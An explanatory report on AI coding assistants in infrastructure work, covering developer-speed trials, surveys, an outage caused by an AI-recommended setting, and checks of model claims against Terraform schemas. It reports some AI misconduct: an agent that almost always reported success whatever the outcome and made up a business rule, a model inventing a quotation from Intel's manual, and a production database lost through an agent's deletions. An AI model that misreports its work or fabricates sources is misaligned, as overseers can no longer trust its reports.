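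The calculation leaves out several factors. Engineers also have to review proposals that work, and ten minutes of review per answer would raise the 15% threshold to 45%. But a failed attempt can teach an engineer something that makes the task quicker afterwards. If an agent works by itself while the engineer does something else, only the interruptions count towards c. The formula also counts only the engineer's minutes, not the harm from an exposed service or an outage.

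### Trials of developer speed

The best-known trial comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading models of early 2025.

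The tasks took 19% longer with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this result with the developers' own estimates. Before each task, they forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this would mean a forecast of 76 minutes, an actual time of 119 minutes, and a later estimate of 80 minutes.

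METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they don't trust its results. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. The returning developers needed 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

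The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those who did said they held back certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

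METR (2026) regards the measured speed-up as a likely lower bound, because the developers and tasks missing from its data are probably those where AI helps most. METR thinks AI likely made developers faster in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Two trials with older tools also found gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that freelancers from the job site Upwork completed a self-contained programming task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company became 26% more productive on average in the other trial. Junior developers accounted for most of that gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

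The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled the second trial. But the pilot can measure only how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much time either saves over working by hand.

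| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | With and without AI | 19% more time (2 to 39% more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | With and without AI | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | With and without AI | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
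| Copilot trial | Freelancers | With and without AI | 56% faster (21 to 89%) |
| Trial at three companies | 4,867 developers | With and without AI | 26% more productive |
| METR, November 2026 | People optimising a script | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | Same result after 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

The time model offers one explanation for the differences. Developers who know their project well can do a task by hand quickly, so m is small and the threshold is high. If the task takes them 10 minutes by hand and recognising an error takes 3, proposals have to work in more than 38% of cases to save time. Newcomers have more to gain, but they may also take longer to recognise an error. Someone who would need 90 minutes by hand and an hour to see that a proposal is wrong has a threshold of 41%, almost the same as the expert's. Developers who write Terraform only occasionally are often in the newcomer's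 position.

METR's script task suits AI especially well because each run of the script produces a time, which lets participants quickly discard changes that don't help. Plenty of infrastructure work has no such measure, and engineers may have to deploy a proposed change before they can judge it.

None of these trials was specifically about infrastructure code, and they measured the total effect of the tools. If AI saved a developer three hours on one task and wasted two on another, only the difference would affect the average. Developers could therefore be clearly faster overall and still lose a lot of time on requests that can't be met.

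The results are also hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a single study typically uses five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial no longer describes current tools. The trial's most useful result is how badly the developers judged their own speed, because most of the other evidence comes from self-reports.

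### What developers say in surveys

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), the usual source for complaints about AI answers, asked people which problems or frustrations they had encountered when using AI tools and let them choose more than one. Of 31,476 respondents, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" and 45.2% chose "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming". Only 4% had encountered no problems.

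The question did not measure how often this happens or how many hours it takes. A developer who ran into one almost-right answer all year could tick the same box as one who gets them daily. The second option doesn't specify what the debugging takes longer than, though most people presumably compared it with debugging their own code. "Almost right" also covers far more than impossible configurations, including errors like a wrong subnet in a Terraform file. A plan built around a product feature that doesn't exist is too wrong to count as almost right.

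In the same survey, about 70% of the respondents who rated the effects of AI agents agreed that agents had reduced the time they spend on specific tasks. The two findings are compatible, since a tool can save time on most tasks and waste it on others.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of 14,304 respondents said that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow counts 87% as expressing some trust and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before, but much of the increase may come from the new wording, because the 2025 question offered only degrees of trust and distrust, without conditions. The 48% fits the time model well, because easy verification means a small c.

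Respondents also seem to find AI helpful for debugging. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), 73% rated it useful or very useful for debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). This rating covers debugging with the help of AI, whereas the 2025 complaint was about debugging code that AI had written, so the two findings don't conflict.

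Relatively few of these developers use AI for infrastructure. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, compared with 61% for debugging. The respondents are not a random sample, as Our World in Data points out, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has conflicting interests in AI, because chatbots have taken visitors away from its question-and-answer site, but it sells its data to companies that develop AI.

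Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking development work, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025. Of the developers, 99% said AI saved them time and 68% said it saved them more than ten hours a week (Atlassian, 2025). A year later, the share reporting savings of ten hours or more had fallen to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

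The tools improved during that year, so they probably didn't become that much less useful. Developers may now be comparing their work with last year's, when they also used AI, or they may be estimating more carefully. METR's developers got even the direction of the effect wrong, so neither the 68% nor the 26% reliably measures hours saved.

### Two surveys from companies that sell testing and debugging tools

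Two reports from October 2026 are closer to infrastructure work, but both come from companies that profit from the problem they describe.

LocalStack sells the cloud emulator that Nekrasov and colleagues used in place of AWS, and its report presents slow and unreliable shared test environments as a major obstacle. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the survey answers but doesn't give the number of respondents. 54% of respondents said they encounter more bugs in AI-generated code, and nearly half said human-written code is easier to debug. However, 65% said their teams now produce at least twice as much code as before, which could lead to more bugs even if the code is no worse.

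The most useful figure for the time model comes from a LocalStack survey, in which 42% of respondents said their staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing, takes more than ten minutes to incorporate each code update. If an engineer can recognise a wrong proposal only in staging, every suggested fix adds that wait to c. For these respondents, six fixes would take at least an hour, not counting time spent reading logs. An emulator shortens the wait, though LocalStack sells one and so has an interest in drawing attention to the delay.

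Almost all respondents (97%) also reported production failures that staging can't reliably catch. The examples include quota differences, failed permission policies and network problems. Many of these would affect human-written code just as much.

Pogorelec also reports that, by respondents' estimates, nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reaches production. Not all of this is lost time, because engineers also throw away experiments and prototypes, and a draft that a model wrote in one minute may have taken up very little of an engineer's time.

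The other report comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes its results for LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. In July and August, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. In the previous six months, 81% of their organisations had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. For 93%, an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause.

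The 93% figure is the survey result most relevant to the long debugging sessions in which an engineer working with a model pursues a false explanation. But a large company investigates many faults, and a single wrong diagnosis was presumably enough for it to answer yes. The figure therefore suggests that wrong diagnoses are widespread. It doesn't show whether a company loses an hour a year or an hour a day to them.

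Undo's figures for working time are weaker evidence than they look. The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Managers may not know how their staff divide their time, and Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figures from before the companies used AI, when debugging could have taken just as long. If AI writes much of the code, engineers would also spend fewer hours producing it, so debugging would take up a larger part of the week even if nobody debugged for longer.

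The surveys differ on who notices the burden most. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, but in LocalStack's, developers were more worried than managers about bugs and debugging effort. Undo surveyed only leaders, and engineers might have answered differently.

### A week of infrastructure work with Claude Code

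First-hand accounts show gains and losses in the same job, which the surveys mostly cover separately. Sarah Savage runs the WordPress hosting service WPConcierge alone. Its AWS infrastructure had grown through manual changes on Amazon's website. In *My week with Claude Code*, Savage describes using Claude Code for 62 hours on this infrastructure and related code, including Terraform for a new set-up.

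By Claude's estimate, the work would have taken a person 344 hours. Savage calls this four and a half months of work, but at 40 hours a week it is less than nine weeks. Nobody measured the 344 hours, and a model's estimate of its own usefulness deserves at least as much doubt as a developer's. Still, Savage would have lost time only if the estimate were more than five and a half times too high. If it were twice the true figure, Savage would still have saved 110 hours.

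Some of these hours were not strictly savings, because Savage had put off much of the work for a long time and might never have done it by hand. METR (2026) draws a similar distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers, which asked how much more value they create with AI instead of how much faster they work. A tool can make somebody more productive by making small jobs worth doing. For example, Savage used Claude to switch off automatic renewal for domain names that were no longer needed, which saved more than $2,000 a year.

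The clearest saving came from a routine job. Claude labelled 171 AWS resources in minutes, and Savage thinks writing a script for this would probably have taken hours. The job suits a language model because AWS's interface has a function for labelling, and an engineer can list the labels afterwards to check them. In the time model, this job has a large m, a high p and a small c.

The worst loss came from a setting that was valid but too low. Savage had asked Claude how much throughput (data transferred per second) the shared file storage needed, and used the value it recommended. That value was right for normal operation, but the websites ran partly on spot instances, cheap servers that Amazon can take back at short notice. One day Amazon took back many of them. About ten services restarted at once and loaded all their plug-ins from the shared storage, which could not keep up. The services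 then failed their health checks and restarted again, which added to the load.

Claude first correctly detected that there were too many database connections and recommended a larger database server. Savage made the change, but the websites stayed down. Savage then checked whether the storage had used up its allowance for short bursts of traffic, and asked Claude whether Amazon had been taking back servers. Together, the two answers explained the failure. Savage raised the throughput and restarted the services in batches.

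The outage lasted almost two hours and was the company's first. Checking that each setting existed would not have prevented it, because every setting was real. Two hours of working time is small compared with the savings Claude estimated, but customers' websites were also down, and the time Savage saved on labels and domain names did not help those customers.

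## When to trust a model's claim that something is possible

A setting can exist and still be the wrong one, as in Savage's outage. An engineer who asks whether something can be done therefore needs to know whether the feature exists and whether it does the job in their own set-up. A model's "yes" implies both, but it isn't proof of either.

### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
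|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | Very little | Nearly everything |
| A line in the current official documentation | The developer offers the feature for the purpose described | Whether it works in the installed version and in this account |
| An entry in the provider schema | The installed provider accepts the name in that place | Which values the platform accepts and what the setting does |
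| A plan that passes | Terraform can work out the changes from these files and values | Quotas, most permissions, settings without effect |
| A small deployed example whose effect somebody has checked | The feature works in that account, region and version | Larger set-ups, other regions, later versions |

Terraform checks the files against the schema, then plans, then deploys, so a working deployment makes the earlier tests unnecessary. Documentation is still useful because it explains what a setting is for and whether the developer intends to keep it.

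The engineer has to open the documentation rather than rely on the model's quotation of it. Dasu and colleagues describe an answer in which gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about processors with an invented quotation from Intel's manual. The documentation also has to match the installed version. In one example from HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP Server*, the assistant requests the documentation for the "latest" version of a provider, which can mislead a team that uses an older one.

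Confirming that a name exists does not show that it is the right one. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended the Python package `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. A package of that name exists but has nothing to do with oscilloscopes, so a registry search would not have revealed the mistake. For the same reason, a deployed example proves little until somebody checks its effect. For a private load balancer, the engineer should check that the service can't be opened from outside the company's network.

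### Testing an argument against the provider schema

`terraform validate` rejects a name that the schema doesn't have, but it seldom shows where the name would be valid. An engineer can find out by searching the schema. A reply in the forum thread *Terraform JSON schemas for bazel rule creation* explains how to get it: write a small configuration that refers to the provider, run `terraform init`, and export the schema. These commands then look for `volume_size` in Amazon's virtual server:

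```sh
terraform init
terraform providers schema -json > schema.json

jq -c '.provider_schemas["registry.terraform.io/hashicorp/aws"]
  | .resource_schemas.aws_instance.block
  | paths | select(.[-1] == "volume_size")' schema.json
```

The output lists every place where the name occurs in that resource type:

```text
["block_types","ebs_block_device","block","attributes","volume_size"]
["block_types","root_block_device","block","attributes","volume_size"]
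```

`volume_size` is therefore valid inside two nested blocks and invalid directly under `aws_instance`. If the search finds nothing, the engineer can delete `.aws_instance.block` from the command and search all of the provider's resource types. If the name appears elsewhere, the model probably put a real name in the wrong place; otherwise, the installed version has no such argument.

An empty result can also come from a typing error in the command or from a different registry address, such as the one OpenTofu uses for its providers. The engineer should first search for an argument that certainly exists, such as `ami`, and trust an empty result only if that search finds it. Searches for `type` or `description` return many irrelevant lines because the JSON format itself uses those words.

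The schema includes some attributes that users cannot set. According to HashiCorp's *terraform providers schema command*, each attribute can carry the flags `required`, `optional` and `computed`. An attribute that is only `computed`, such as a server's `arn` (its unique identifier at Amazon), gets its value from the provider, so a configuration can read it but not set it.

An engineer who doubts that a resource type exists can list all of the provider's types with a command given in Mintlify's *providers schema*. The blogger Techdecline suggests giving the exported schema to the AI assistant, since providers change faster than models do. Giving it only the entry for the relevant resource type is probably safer, because HashiCorp's speakers saw models invent elements even when the prompt included long schemas.

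### Why "no" needs more evidence than "yes"

One working configuration proves that something is possible, at least for that version and account. Failed attempts don't prove that it's impossible, because another configuration might work. That takes a complete list of options that doesn't include it, or an official statement that rules it out. For example, Amazon's API reference rules out a serverless Kafka cluster with three brokers, because its list of settings for serverless clusters doesn't include a broker count. HashiCorp's page on backend blocks explicitly rules out using variables in them.

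If a feature is missing from a Terraform provider's schema, that provider doesn't support it, but the platform still might. Alibaba Cloud's *Terraform RDS Copilot FAQ* warns that the company's Terraform provider does not yet support every feature of every product. An engineer may still be able to use a missing feature through the company's website, its API or another provider.

A model's claim that something is impossible can also be wrong. A model with old training data might treat variables in a Terraform module's source address as invalid, but Terraform has allowed them since version 1.15. A model that uses only the latest documentation might reject `inference_accelerator`, although the block is still valid for a team on provider version 5.99.1.

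Documented cases of a model wrongly saying that something is impossible are hard to find in infrastructure work, but the error may be more common than that suggests. An engineer who receives an invented argument sees an error message and may complain in a forum, while one who believes a wrong "no" gives up or builds a workaround and may never learn of the mistake.

In tests, models tend to say "yes". The open-weight models that Dasu and colleagues tested almost never refused a solvable request. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed correctly. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of its runs.

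Telling a model to be more careful may make it reject tasks that are feasible. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, but a change in the environment makes one of them infeasible. The table shows how many GPT-5.6 Luna handled correctly.

| Set-up | Stopped on infeasible tasks | Completed feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 37 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
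| With an instruction to stop when a task is infeasible | 41 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| With the improved harness | 50 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

With the instruction, the agent made four more correct stops but completed three fewer tasks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and an uncompleted task isn't always a wrong refusal. The improved harness (the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and steps) did better on both measures. One of its additions makes the agent check for evidence that it can or can't get around an obstacle before stopping. This suggests that asking for evidence works better than asking for caution, though the harness included several other changes and roughly doubled the cost.

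### Whether a model's confidence means anything

A model can express confidence through its tone, a stated probability, or by giving the same answer repeatedly. Tone is the least useful of these. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews research finding that words such as "probably" do not reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that models favour decisive answers over hedged ones. The lack of a caveat is therefore not evidence that a feature exists.

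Stated probabilities are easier to test. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of each model then read that model's solutions and estimated the chance that each was correct.

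| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking score, after reading the solution | Ranking score, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct solution than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so these estimates carried very little information. This is worse than overconfidence. If a model always estimated 40 points too high, an engineer could subtract 40, but no adjustment helps when correct and wrong solutions get nearly the same estimate.

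Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would drop the new field. The fix failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for right and wrong solutions almost equally, so it did not help the model tell them apart.

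In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In a second experiment, models earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the tasks, which was the right share, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before.

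A model's confidence seems to be least reliable on hard tasks, where an engineer most needs it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If this holds for infrastructure code, a high confidence estimate is less reliable for an obscure Amazon service than for a storage bucket. None of these studies asked models whether a Terraform argument exists, and newer models may do better.

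A model can repeat the same mistake when asked several times, so this common way to test an answer can fail. Mehta ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 bugs. On 19 of them, it submitted a fix every time, and all five fixes failed. The wrong fixes for a given bug shared only about a third of their code elements, so Mehta overstates their similarity by calling them nearly identical. But they resembled each other far more than fixes for different bugs did, so the model was probably misreading the problem in a similar way each time.

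Other evidence suggests that agreement is a weak signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that answers a model repeats more often are more often correct, but none of the correlations exceeded 0.6. Asking different models doesn't make agreement reliable either. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether a solution would work before anyone had written it, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Disagreement is more useful to an engineer, because if one answer describes an argument as valid and the next as invalid, at least one is wrong and the schema needs checking.

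### How people judge AI answers

Since models can't reliably flag their own errors, engineers have to notice them, and experiments show that people are not very good at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions, lines of code that check whether a result is as expected, were correct for short functions. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

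Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and they left people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99). A model's claim that something is possible usually comes with reasons, and fluent reasons may persuade an engineer not to check it.

In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% said they require more evidence for changes written by AI. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block such a change, compared with 19.4% for one written by a person. But the paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling a revision as written by AI had no clear effect on their decisions, and they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

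Developers do not always check AI code as carefully as they intend to. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of the surveyed developers said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, and 75.9% had received confident answers that were out of date. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that scientists' confidence in their checking correlated with their trust in the tool (0.33) but hardly at all with how many kinds of check they used (0.05). Confidence in having checked an answer is therefore poor evidence that the check was thorough.

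Knowing that a model wrote the code may help engineers a little. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired AI code. Telling the students that a model had written it increased some of their checking and improved their results on some measures. But the study was small, and Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of a similar label among far more developers. Before reading the model's answer, an engineer could also write down which documentation page would show whether something is possible, though these studies did not test this.

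Using a second model as a reviewer seems to be of limited help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which experts who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Human review, automatic checks or better prompts

Practitioners disagree about what to do. In *AI Coding Assistants and Infrastructure as Code*, Moustakis (2026) argues that agents should have read-only access and never deploy anything themselves. A person should review every change an agent writes, and an automatic pipeline should deploy it after somebody approves it. Moustakis warns that agents may invent module versions, outputs and command-line arguments.

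The database that Grigorev lost strongly supports this position, because only a person could have recognised that the list of deletions included the production system. The case is much weaker for invented arguments. A reviewer who does no better than the participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues would miss about half of the errors, while `terraform validate` catches nearly all of them in seconds. Reviewing everything also tires people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects complaints about review fatigue and about polished code that hides its flaws. Moustakis acknowledges that people can develop "approval fatigue" when an agent constantly asks for permission, and recommends technical barriers as well.

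Others expect agents to remove the problem by checking their own work. In *terraform mcp server updates stacks support new tools and tips*, HashiCorp advertises its documentation servers as giving AI the data it needs "to stop hallucinating". Willison's argument that invented names are the least dangerous mistakes supports this view. Moustakis demonstrates the approach with a script that runs `terraform validate` whenever Claude Code edits a Terraform file. When the agent adds `totally_fake_attribute` to a server, the script immediately returns the error with an instruction to fix it, although the bad line is already in the file by then.

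The evidence mostly supports this view for names that the schema covers. In Jouini's tests, few of GPT-4o's configurations still failed `validate` when the model had documentation and retries. The view does not hold for mistakes that cause no error. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software that rejected wrong field names but accepted poor decisions. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job. In one case it made up a rule that damaged circuit boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code for it. A Terraform agent could similarly remove an impossible requirement, get a clean plan and report success.

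A third group blames vague prompts. Alibaba Cloud advises users who get the wrong resource type from its assistant to add details such as the product code. This advice is sensible when several designs would fit the request, and Laban and colleagues also found that models do better when they receive all the requirements at once.

Precise prompts don't make a model's facts correct. A request for a serverless Kafka cluster with three brokers is clear, and more detail wouldn't make it feasible. Better instructions for the agent may not help much either. When Mehta told GPT-5 to state its understanding of a bug before editing, the share of successful runs rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. With an instruction to write a failing test first, the share was 44.0%. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that structured prompting was widespread among the developers surveyed, but most had still received outdated answers.

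The three positions suit different kinds of errors. A program should check names, because it does so faster and more accurately than a person. The user has to state requirements that no documentation contains. People should spend their review time on deletions, permissions, public access and costs, where the configuration can be valid and still be wrong. Moustakis's similar list of changes that need human approval includes access roles, firewall rules, network routes, production files, provider upgrades and backends.

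### Matching the evidence to the risk

A check is worth its time if it takes less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. If a check takes k minutes, a wrong claim would cost L minutes, and the claim is wrong with probability w, the engineer should do the check when

w > k / L

A check saves time on average if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would waste, is greater than the time the check takes. This assumes that the check would catch the error. Suppose a schema test takes 3 minutes. If a wrong claim would waste 15 minutes, the test is worth running when the chance of an error is above 20%. If it would waste a working day of 480 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, so the test is nearly always worth running. For the same loss, a 40-minute trial deployment is worth running when the chance of an error is above about 8%. These numbers are only examples, and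 an outage or a leak does harm beyond lost working time.

The value of w is higher for features that came out recently or that few companies use, because a model has seen few examples of them. The model's stated confidence doesn't indicate how much it knows about them.

| | Common feature | New or obscure feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure is cheap and easy to undo** | Run `validate` and try it | Search the schema, then deploy a small example |
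| **Failure is expensive or permanent** | Read the documentation, have a second person read the plan | Find the documentation for the exact version, deploy an example in a separate account, check its effect, and only then review the plan for production |

The most expensive claims are often about product features rather than code. A team might choose a product for a feature that a model described, such as the sandbox that ChatGPT attributed to Terraform Enterprise. The team can't check such a feature against a schema, and it may have to buy the product before it can try a deployment. It should find the feature in the official documentation or get the vendor's written confirmation before relying on it.
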